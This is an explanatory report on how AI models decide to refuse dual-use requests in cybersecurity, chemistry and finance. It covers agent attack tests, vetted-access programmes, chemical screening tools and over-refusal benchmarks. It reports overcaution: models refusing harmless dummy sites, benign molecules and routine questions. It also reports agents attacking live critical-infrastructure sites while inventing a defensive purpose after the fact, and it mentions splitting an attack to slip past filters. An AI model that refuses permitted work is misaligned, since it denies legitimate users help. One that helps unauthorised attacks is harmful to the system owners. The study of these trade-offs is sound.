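AI agents have an advantage over a chatbot that only reads a request, because they can look at the system they have been told to attack. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether agents use this advantage. The researchers, from the security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, let eight models run commands without supervision and asked them to attack websites.

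In one setting, the researchers built bare dummy sites as targets, each demonstrating a single flaw. Attacking these sites could do no harm, but each appeared under a real website's address. In a more realistic setting, the agents saw live websites from government, healthcare, power and transport, into which the researchers had blended their own vulnerable pages. Each model attempted 20 tasks five times in each setting.

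| Model | Refused harmless dummy targets | Refused in the realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | At most 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | At most 5% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | At most 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the security task on every harmless dummy target and on none of the realistic ones. In refusing the dummies, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet cited the address as a sign of a real production website, though a look at the page would have suggested otherwise. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful model on the dummies, but Jones and colleagues attribute this to a general reluctance to refuse security tasks rather than to better judgment of the target.

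The address can't explain why refusals fell sharply in the realistic setting, because both settings showed real addresses. The wording of the requests probably contributed, since models that went ahead mostly justified doing so afterwards by citing information in the request. In general, the models' decisions depended on the written address and the request, not on the actual machine.

In the realistic setting, models examined the target and then refused, as Jones and colleagues wanted, in only 18 of the 800 runs. GPT-5.2 made 13 of those refusals. It refused another 49 times in that setting without examining the target. Those refusals were correct by the researchers' standard, but it would presumably have refused a harmless site at the same address too.

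Models often complied even when they recognised that a system was live. In a third setting, the agents had only to study unmodified live websites and draft a plan for testing them. After loading the first page, the models correctly identified the site as live in 44% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. Six of the eight never refused, and the highest refusal rate was 13%. This may be partly because drafting a plan is less dangerous than carrying it out. When the researchers asked the models why they had complied, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose, which the models had supplied themselves, since no request had stated one. A model's account of its own decision may be wrong.

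### Judging the technical content alone

If claims about purpose are unreliable, a filter could ignore them. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They begin with two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, copy those files elsewhere and delete the activity logs. The requests differed only in their introductory text, but three leading models refused one and carried out the other.

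Their framework has experts rate what a request would accomplish, whatever reason the user gives, on five scales:

- *Offensive action contribution* is the share of an attack's work that the model would do.
- *Offensive risk* combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is, assuming the user means harm.
- *Technical complexity* is the level of expertise that the answer would supply.
- *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve a system's security.
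- *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often honest defenders make similar requests.

A model that checks a private program for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack. It contributes a little if it finds common security flaws, and a meaningful part if it writes exploits for them. If it also finds vulnerable systems on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack.

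A developer then chooses which combinations of ratings to allow. Linder and colleagues give three example policies without recommending one. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under that policy, a model would refuse a request to review a company's domain settings and suggest safer ones, because experts rated the request's offensive risk as medium. The other two policies would allow it.

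The ratings provide much of the information the threshold rule needs. Offensive risk helps to estimate how serious a missed harm would be, and defensive benefit helps to estimate how serious a false refusal would be. But estimating the probability of harm requires knowing how often attackers make a request as well as how often defenders do, because a request that is common among defenders can be even more common among attackers. Linder and colleagues suggest that a later version could include the frequency of illegitimate use, since the ratio of legitimate to illegitimate use may matter more than either frequency alone.

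Even perfect ratings would not show whether the requester is authorised. A contracted tester and an intruder who send the same request get the same ratings and therefore the same answer. This is deliberate, since it means an intruder gains nothing by pretending to be a tester. But it also means that a policy must either help both or refuse both.

Campbell and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the student competition. They want models to judge a user's intent from more of the conversation, because judging requests by their resemblance to harmful material punishes defenders. Linder and colleagues reply, in effect, that a user who means harm can hide it. That is a strong objection to trusting innocent explanations, which are easy to invent, but a much weaker one to trusting admissions of guilt. Few honest people claim to be stealing passwords, so a filter that ignored such a statement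 would discard good evidence. A developer could have a model give no weight to innocent explanations and still refuse when a user states a criminal purpose.

The framework also needs people, or a model trained on their labels, to assign ratings consistently. The experts who developed it disagreed about some ratings, such as how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows networks store password information. They found the frequency of legitimate use especially subjective, because their estimates depended on where each of them had worked. Because the framework rates requests one at a time, an attacker can split an attack into pieces that each receive a low rating. Linder and colleagues therefore consider the framework necessary but not sufficient, and suggest adding partial answers and wider access for verified users.

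### Inspecting the target first

Jones and colleagues propose that an agent should work out what kind of system a target is before deciding whether to attack it. The agent would check the site's security certificate, its technical responses and the content of its pages. They say agents should always help with obvious practice systems and always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems. For everything else, which covers most security work, the decision would depend on context.

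Inspecting the target would correct refusals involving dummy sites, if the agent acted on what it found. It would also help an agent recognise a hospital's live system when the request was misleading. But inspection can't show whether the owner has agreed to an attack, because a hospital's website looks the same to a hired tester as to a criminal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't reliably verify authorisation. In some of its explanations afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 asked for documents proving authorisation, but the researchers point out that these are easy to forge.

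Under their rule for critical systems, agents refuse everyone, so the question doesn't arise. That may be reasonable where a successful attack could endanger lives, but hospitals and power companies also need to test their defences, and the testers they hire couldn't use agents. Inspection also has to stay limited. Loading a web page is harmless, but a thorough scan is often an attacker's first step, and Anthropic classes even scans of publicly accessible systems as dual-use.

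Inspecting the target could help an agent avoid many needless refusals. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to attack a website. In 600 cases the target is a practice site, and 40 of the other 400 people lack the owner's permission. An agent that can't tell the targets apart faces a 4% chance of harm with each request. If its threshold for refusing is a 1% chance of harm, it should refuse all 1,000 requests, including the 960 legitimate ones.

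If the agent inspects each target and recognises every practice site, it can help those 600 people and refuse the other 400. False refusals fall from 960 to 360, and the agent still assists no unauthorised attack. Each of the 400 refused requests has a 10% chance of being unauthorised, however closely the agent examines the website. The agent would need evidence from the systems' owners to help the 360 legitimate testers without also helping the 40 intruders.

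## Verifying who is asking and what they are authorised to do

Anthropic and OpenAI vet security testers, much as banks and chemical suppliers vet their customers, but don't ask a system's owner to confirm each test. The tester sends the company evidence of who they are and what work they do. If the company approves, it relaxes the safeguards on that person's or organisation's account.

The check happens outside the conversation and usually only once. Afterwards, two accounts can send the same request and get different answers. Users no longer have to convince the model that they are honest.

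### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work by default. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes how an independent researcher can get access. In September 2026, the block made Claude Code stop partway through an answer to van de Meer and switch to an older model. Van de Meer then applied to the verification programme with a government photo ID, a description of the work, and public evidence that included a blog. The approval applied to the account's organisation, so it would not have carried over to an employer's account.

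At that time, all approved users had the same access. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three access tiers, which now include its Mythos models. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
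| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of professional security testing | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a list of work the tier below doesn't allow |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

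For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a real security programme and that the team has relevant skills. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

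Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data or devices, and attacks that knock a service offline. It also prohibits any request that states a malicious intent, even from an approved user. The filters may block approved users' permitted work by mistake.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels in May 2026. The first was GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards. The second was the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders. The third was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive.

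OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with two requests, showing responses at two levels for each. One request was for code demonstrating an attack on a published flaw in web software. With the usual safeguards, the system either flagged the chat or declined and offered tools to detect the flaw. A verified account received the attack code and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

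The other request was to use that attack on a live target at a named address. The responses differed only because of the access level. GPT-5.5 declined even for a verified user, and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and reported that it had broken into a test service. Neither request mentioned permission, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's published answer includes no question about who owned the target.

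In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse because of its own training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of requests for advanced attack work:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
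|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, so verified testers also needed a differently trained model. In one published example, the request was for a tool to bypass a Mac's protection for stored passwords and read the browser's saved login data, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The test measures how readily each model complies, but not how often the person it helps would have permission.

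OpenAI has since restricted its newest models further. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of Red customers in November, with the rest due to follow within weeks. OpenAI says its newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their usual safeguards for Blue users. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though the August announcement offered both tiers to individuals and organisations. Google's similar programme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders a Gemini model without its cybersecurity safeguards.

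### Identity is not permission

These programmes check a person's or organisation's documents, such as a passport, a business registration or a professional certificate. But those documents don't show which systems a tester may attack or when that permission expires, so a tester still has an approved account after their contract ends.

Anthropic and OpenAI rely mostly on users' word that they have permission to test a system. In-house and government teams that apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI requires approved users to agree not to test systems without permission or beyond its scope. Neither company's published rules describe checking each target before an attack.

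A promise from an identified person is still worth more than an anonymous claim, because someone who breaks it can lose access and the company knows whom to report. Monitoring may also reveal that an approved account is attacking systems unrelated to its stated work, though possibly only after the damage is done.

The earlier example of website attacks shows how good a programme has to be. Of the 400 requests that didn't involve practice sites, 40 were unauthorised, so refusing them all meant 360 false refusals. Suppose a programme approves 270 of the 360 legitimate testers and 2 of the 40 intruders, and the agent helps only approved users. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the loss is 2 × 100 + 90 = 290, compared with 360 for refusing all 400 requests.

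If the programme approved a third intruder, the loss would be 390, and refusing everyone would be better. The 40 can include respected professionals who exceed their permission and would easily pass an identity check. A programme therefore has to deter or detect misuse by approved users as well as keep impostors out.

Outsiders can't tell whether the real programmes are that good. Neither company's programme documents give figures for applications approved, honest users wrongly blocked, or approved users caught misusing their access, so it is unclear whether the companies are approving too many people or too few.

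### Stolen and shared accounts

Approval makes an account more valuable to a thief, so both companies require stronger protection. OpenAI requires individual users to have a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that can't be copied off it, so a thief who has only tricked the user into revealing a password can't sign in.

Anthropic is tightening its rules for API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. Organisations with Defense Access currently have to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they won't be able to use API keys at all. Organisations with Red Team Access also have to confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network connections, though Anthropic again relies largely on the applicant's word.

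A hardware key doesn't stop its owner from lending it to someone or misusing the account. Shared access is also sometimes deliberate. On Anthropic's Team plans, for example, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work. But on the higher tiers, organisations can add only members of the team named in the application, and exceeding the user limit in Anthropic's developer console suspends access for all the organisation's workspaces there.

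### Work for clients

Anthropic treats security work for clients as "external use", which needs a second approval for each service a firm offers. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm's own staff must operate Claude and review the results, and the client may receive only the finished work.

This second approval covers the service but not each job. An approved firm might test 50 clients a year and would still be responsible for making sure that each had agreed.

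OpenAI lets approved users test other people's systems if they have explicit permission, but does not let them give customers access to the model. Firms that want to build the model into their own products or services can apply to a separate partner programme.

### Independent researchers and missing documents

Independent researchers find many flaws, often through bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report them. Anthropic and OpenAI accept individuals only at the lower tier, so a researcher who needs to write attack tools must belong to an approved organisation.

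Honest applicants can also fail the checks. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being found ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not explain or override the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

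Another forum user had been approved for more than a month before losing access because of a technical fault at OpenAI. According to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, the user reapplied as instructed and was found ineligible. The two complaints show how little an applicant can do about such an error, though they are too few to establish how common these errors are.

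OpenAI has since apologised for the fault, which affected other Blue accounts too, and asked those users to reapply, though it didn't guarantee approval. It now allows another attempt if the verification page offers one, but support staff still can't explain or change a decision. This secrecy makes it harder for criminals to learn how to pass, but it also stops honest applicants from correcting mistakes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and suggests they provide stronger evidence.

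People in countries with weak official records may have no stronger evidence to offer. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may ask for a live selfie. It asks organisations for a business registration number. Applicants can upload the full document if a register or certificate is not online, but this does not help people who have no records.

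OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in regions where its Daybreak programme is unavailable. A researcher in one of those regions can't get access even with a good record of reporting flaws, while a criminal with a genuine passport may pass the identity check.

### Privacy

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which approved users accept closer monitoring and face fewer blocks. Users must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff may review conversations that the automated systems flag.

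Security work makes such records unusually sensitive. A tester's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's network, and anyone who stole the records could use them to break in. The client may never have agreed to let an AI company keep that information.

Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme internally without data retention. Others may later be able to keep the records in their own cloud storage instead of with Anthropic. Anthropic offers both options only to organisations, so an independent researcher has to accept retention or do without the programme.

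OpenAI doesn't automatically exempt approved users from data retention. Customers who have an exemption need an additional safety-processing system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

Neither company checks each target in advance, so keeping conversation records may be each company's best chance of noticing that an approved user is attacking someone without permission.

### Who decides who counts as a defender

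These programmes give a few companies considerable power over who can use the best tools for finding software flaws. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). That month, Anthropic's filters blocked a security practitioner's question about new settings in git, a program for tracking changes to code. The practitioner, Helton, complained in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) that Anthropic was hand-selecting who could use Mythos.

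Anthropic responded to the general concern in June by saying that a wider release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It has since opened the programme to individuals and many more organisations. OpenAI has argued for wider access from the start, saying that defenders need these tools before attackers use similar ones at scale.

OpenAI doesn't approve every honest applicant. It also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This may favour a large security company over the only technician at a small hospital, even though the hospital may have fewer other ways to protect itself. The Next Web objects that OpenAI's published safety framework governs what its models can do but not who gets access to them.

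Lack of access matters most during an attack. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who says that staff at the AI company Hugging Face could not use leading models while responding to a break-in. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue solves this problem, but it does so only for people who apply in advance, because even Anthropic's fastest target of two days is too slow for an attack already under way.

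Governments also influence who gets access. In June 2026 OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners approved by the Trump administration. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. Earlier that month, the administration's export controls on Fable 5 had barred foreign nationals from using the model, so Anthropic took it offline for everyone.

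Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, which may know things about power grids and their operators that Anthropic doesn't. But this means a foreign grid operator needs US government approval to test its own systems with Claude. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine, which faces persistent Russian cyberattacks. In that case a company decided which state to help, though few people would object to the choice.

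### Permission that software could check

A better system would let the owner of a target system give permission in a form that software could verify. OpenAI comes close to asking for this when it says wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised. It mentions limiting approval to particular uses, but doesn't propose a format for an owner's permission.

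Existing tools could, in principle, verify a tester's authorisation. The owner could write a short record that names the tester's account, the systems covered, the permitted methods and the start and end dates, then sign it with a private key. The agent's software could check the signature against the owner's public key, so the model wouldn't have to judge whether a document looked genuine. The software could then block connections to any system not on the list, and block all connections once the permission had expired.

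The hardest part would be proving that the signer has authority over the system. The software could ask the signer to place a code on the website, but this would only prove control of the site, which an intruder who had already broken in could also have. The website may also run on a hosting company's servers, where the site's owner can't give permission to attack other customers. Large organisations could register a public key in advance, but small ones might not.

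Part of this system is already available. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions are authorised, and its coding agent, Codex, has permission settings that can enforce those limits. These settings can stop an honest team's agent from accessing the wrong server by mistake. But users write the settings themselves, so an intruder could list a victim's address as authorised.

Goller also says that enforcement has to happen in the customer's own infrastructure, not in the model. That works for an agent that attacks a system through a controlled connection. But if a chatbot writes an exploit and the user copies it to another computer, the signed permission no longer limits its use. The owner may have agreed to a test of one server on one day, but the same code could later work against a stranger's server.

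## Chemistry: the buyer, the quantity and the purpose

Because the same substance can be a medicine, an industrial material or a weapon, governments were checking the buyers of dangerous chemicals long before AI companies began checking security testers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon and doctors now inject in tiny doses to treat migraines. It also cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about how such a substance acts on the body therefore seldom reveals why someone is asking.

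### A treaty that defines weapons by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, defines them partly by purpose. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

The rule about quantity makes a claim about purpose easier to test. Inspectors can't observe a laboratory's intentions, but if it says it does medical research, they can ask why it has tonnes of a chemical that such research would use by the gram.

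The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers high-risk chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including those that armies developed as weapons. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities, and Schedule 2 lies between them. According to UK government guidance (2016), any declared Schedule 1 production site is subject to inspection. A Schedule 2 site is subject to inspection only if it handles more than a set amount in a year, from 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes depending on the chemical.

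Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. An unlisted poison is a weapon if its owner means to attack people with it, and a listed chemical may be lawful in a research laboratory.

### Checks on people who buy explosive precursors

Explosive precursors are chemicals that people can use to make explosives, though most also have ordinary uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from buying some of them above set concentrations, unless their country offers licences and they hold one. The licensing authority must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant would store the chemical and whether they have a criminal record.

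At each sale to a licence holder, the seller checks the buyer's identity and licence and records the amount on the licence. A business doesn't need a licence, but it must state its trade and what it will use the chemical for, and the seller must judge whether that use fits the trade. The seller can skip these questions if it has checked the customer within the past year and the new order is similar to earlier ones.

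Sellers must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, even if they refuse the sale. Warning signs include a buyer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or combination of chemicals, won't show identification, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Most of these signs appear only when someone tries to buy. A person who asks a chatbot about the same chemical hasn't placed an order and may not have given a name.

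A business can still lie about its plans, but the lie has to fit its trade and its order. The seller must also keep the declaration for 18 months, so investigators can later compare it with what the business did.

### What a control list can settle

A model with a suitable tool can look up whether a compound is on a control list. The searchable online version of OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals*, for example, covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals. Such a search can't show whether the person asking has a licence or will pass the product to someone else.

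Early chemistry agents used lists to screen for dangerous molecules. ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to chemistry software in 2023, checked a requested molecule against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors before planning how to make it.

Matching a compound to a list can be difficult because chemists can identify the same compound by a name, a registry number or a string of characters describing its structure. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) cites a study of Coscientist, another early agent, in which safeguards based on a compound's name failed when the request used a less recognisable identifier. Software can largely solve this by converting every identifier to a structure before checking the list.

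Unlisted relatives are a harder problem. Makers of designer drugs often change a controlled drug slightly to produce a compound that has similar effects but isn't on the list. Some entries in the treaty's schedules cover whole families of compounds, including every combination of certain chemical groups, but a new compound can still fall just outside the family.

Software can also measure how similar two structures are and flag close relatives of listed compounds. But *ChemGuard-MS* points out that similarity alone doesn't show that two compounds are equally hazardous. A looser similarity rule would catch more designer drugs but also flag more medicines. Even an exact match can flag lawful work, such as a police laboratory's question about a drug it has to identify.

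### Newer safeguards for chemistry

Newer safeguards also check what the user wants to do with a compound. *ChemGuard-MS* screens the compound and the requested activity separately, so it can treat a request to identify a controlled drug differently from a request to make it.

*SafeMol* (2026) trains a model to make this distinction itself. The researchers tested it on requests for experimental procedures involving hazardous molecules and on legitimate tasks involving the same molecules. Training made the model safer on the first group, and it still responded appropriately to the second. The trained model also wrongly refused some requests about harmless molecules, and these did not especially resemble the hazardous ones.

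An agent can also reach a dangerous result through steps that each look harmless. In an example from *SciTrace* (2026), an agent searched the scientific literature, planned how to make a compound and simulated a reaction. An existing safeguard approved each step. The paper's new system examined the steps together, detected that they led to a Schedule 1 chemical and stopped the agent.

These systems can interpret a request more accurately, but they still can't tell a licensed laboratory from a criminal.

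For the most dangerous chemicals, a developer may not need to know who is asking. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who ask how to make a compound intend harm. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the model should refuse only when the chance of harmful intent is above about 1%, so it should answer. If the compound is a nerve agent and a missed harm is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million, so the model should refuse everyone. Few people would lose much, since these agents have little or no peaceful use.

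### How often models refuse

Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful chemistry questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8b refused 92.7% of explicitly harmful questions and Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct refused 1.3%. Most of the other models also refused very few. But a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful questions.

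Harmful test questions often reveal their purpose. One in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) asks how to modify a named compound to make it more harmful. A model can recognise the harmful purpose from the question alone, so such questions don't test the harder case of an innocent-looking request.

Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), who work at the chemistry lab automation company Onepot AI, measured both kinds of error in *onepot-Bench 0*. They asked 11 models how to make 282 molecules. Fifty were harmless, and the rest were explosives, poisons, chemical weapons, controlled drugs and substances banned in sport. The table shows refusal rates for nine of the models, all run at their highest reasoning setting except DeepSeek V4 Flash, which ran at its default.

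| Model | Refused requests for harmless molecules | Refused requests for controlled or dangerous molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% |

These rates exclude answers that revealed some of the relevant chemistry before the model refused or the provider cut the answer off. That happened in 22% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about controlled or dangerous molecules.

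Fable 5 also refused 75 of 800 routine questions about properties such as a molecule's weight or number of rings. Most of these refusals concerned biologics (medicines such as proteins). When Wang and colleagues sent the refused questions to Opus 5, as Anthropic's own system does, the overall score rose from 87.5% to 96.4%. Falling back to a weaker model can therefore make up for most false refusals when the questions are easy.

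It helps less with advanced research. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That month, the company's plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models. Anthropic had also enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its stronger Mythos models. Its cybersecurity programme gives testers similar access.

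The 50 harmless molecules in the benchmark were not a sample of chemists' everyday requests, so the results don't show how often models would wrongly refuse a working chemist. The benchmark also counts every refusal for a listed substance as correct. That is doubtful for substances banned in sport, since many are ordinary medicines and the ban applies only to athletes. Fable 5 refused 73% of requests for these substances, and GPT-5.5 refused 42%.

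### Molecules that models don't recognise

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 201 designer drugs, most of them relatives of controlled drugs. They scored each model by multiplying the share of harmless requests it answered by the share of other requests it refused, then taking the square root. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero.

When the requests described molecules by their structure, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the controlled and dangerous substances but only 67% on the designer drugs. It refused about 77% of requests in the first group and, judging by the scores, just under half in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 may be recognising known molecules more than assessing their risks. If so, it would tend to miss dangerous molecules that are new, much as a control list does.

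The comparison exaggerates this weakness, because 3 of the 11 classes of designer drugs, including peptides, are enhancement compounds that are not themselves controlled drugs. At the highest reasoning setting, Fable 5 refused every peptide request and GPT-5.5 refused none, yet Fable 5 scores higher on the benchmark for this. If GPT-5.5 had answered every request in these three classes, its refusal rate for the other eight would have been about 65%. That is still lower than its 77% for the controlled and dangerous substances, but the gap is much smaller.

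### Stopping harm at the answer or at the sale

A seller can supply a bottle of a chemical to a school and question an order for a drum delivered to a private address. A model that refuses to discuss the chemical refuses both customers, and people who only want to know how to store it safely. For common industrial chemicals, a check at the sale can prevent harm with far fewer false refusals than a model's refusal to discuss them.

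The main objection is that some knowledge is dangerous before anyone buys anything. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, cites a study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model and generated tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted would be very toxic. Some were related to known chemical weapons. New poisons may not be on any list, so sellers may not know which ingredients to watch. The EU regulation lets a country restrict an unlisted substance only once the country has reasonable grounds to believe that people could use the substance to make explosives.

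An attacker might also use a cloud laboratory and never buy the ingredients. These laboratories run experiments that customers request over the internet, and their own staff and machines handle the materials. The OPCW's advisers warn that monitoring purchases may then give only a partial picture. They also found that some companies offering software for planning chemical synthesis do little or nothing to verify users. They suggest that these companies check a user's identity and, where appropriate, affiliation and purpose before allowing access to advanced features. Cloud laboratories could make similar checks before accepting a job, since they can see both the customer and the requested product.

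Buyers can deceive sellers too, and an AI company sometimes has evidence that a seller lacks. In one case in Anthropic's report, a self-described procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look for goods with civilian and military uses, including German magnetic sensors. The manager claimed the sensors were for civilian medical work, and emails to suppliers hid the final customers. But the manager also wrote briefings with Claude that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls.

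The goods were not chemicals, but the same deception could work on any seller who relies on a buyer's stated purpose. Most of the manager's requests, such as asking for a price quote, looked ordinary, and the deception became clear only when Anthropic considered the requests together.

### Concealment when the purpose is unknown

Anthropic's report also describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for research that could help either medicine or weapons development. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and it was impossible to tell which from the application.

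Anthropic then looked beyond the text and found that the work was to take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. The request had come through a platform that disguised its users' locations, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

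Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. Its uncertainty about their aims was one reason it withheld their names, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The researchers may not have known the ultimate purpose of their work, so even an honest answer about it could have been wrong. Anthropic points to a Soviet weapons programme in which most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

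The concealment partly made up for not knowing what the research was for. It gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, and because disguising a location broke the company's rules, Anthropic could ban the accounts without determining the purpose of the research.

But as with claims of authorisation, the value of this evidence depends on how often honest people do the same. Anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are studying cancer or building a weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

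Hiding the subject of the research is stronger evidence. One researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Few people doing routine research would need to do this, although commercial or government secrecy could also explain it.

Anthropic's filters let most of the toxin work through. The company had designed them to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to judge new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. For work on such compounds, Anthropic concluded that "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" and that access should depend on evidence about the user and their institution.

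## Finance: what is public and who is being paid

Banks and brokers already hold many of the facts that a language model lacks when it writes a share tip or a payment instruction. The law requires them to check some of these facts, such as whether a customer is on a sanctions list. A model running inside a bank can therefore access records that a public chatbot can't. But no one's records contain a trader's intent, which can be the difference between ordinary trading and market manipulation.

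### Inside information

Telling someone to buy shares in a company before Wednesday can be ordinary advice or a crime. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines inside information as precise, non-public information about a company or its securities that would probably move the securities' price significantly if published. It bans trading on such information and recommending that others do so. US law bans trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer.

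Companies release important news through services that record the time, so a model with a news feed could check whether a merger was public when someone recommended the shares. But if the merger was still secret, the feed can't show what the recommendation was based on. An analyst who guessed at the merger from published accounts could write the same sentence as a banker who heard about it from the team arranging it.

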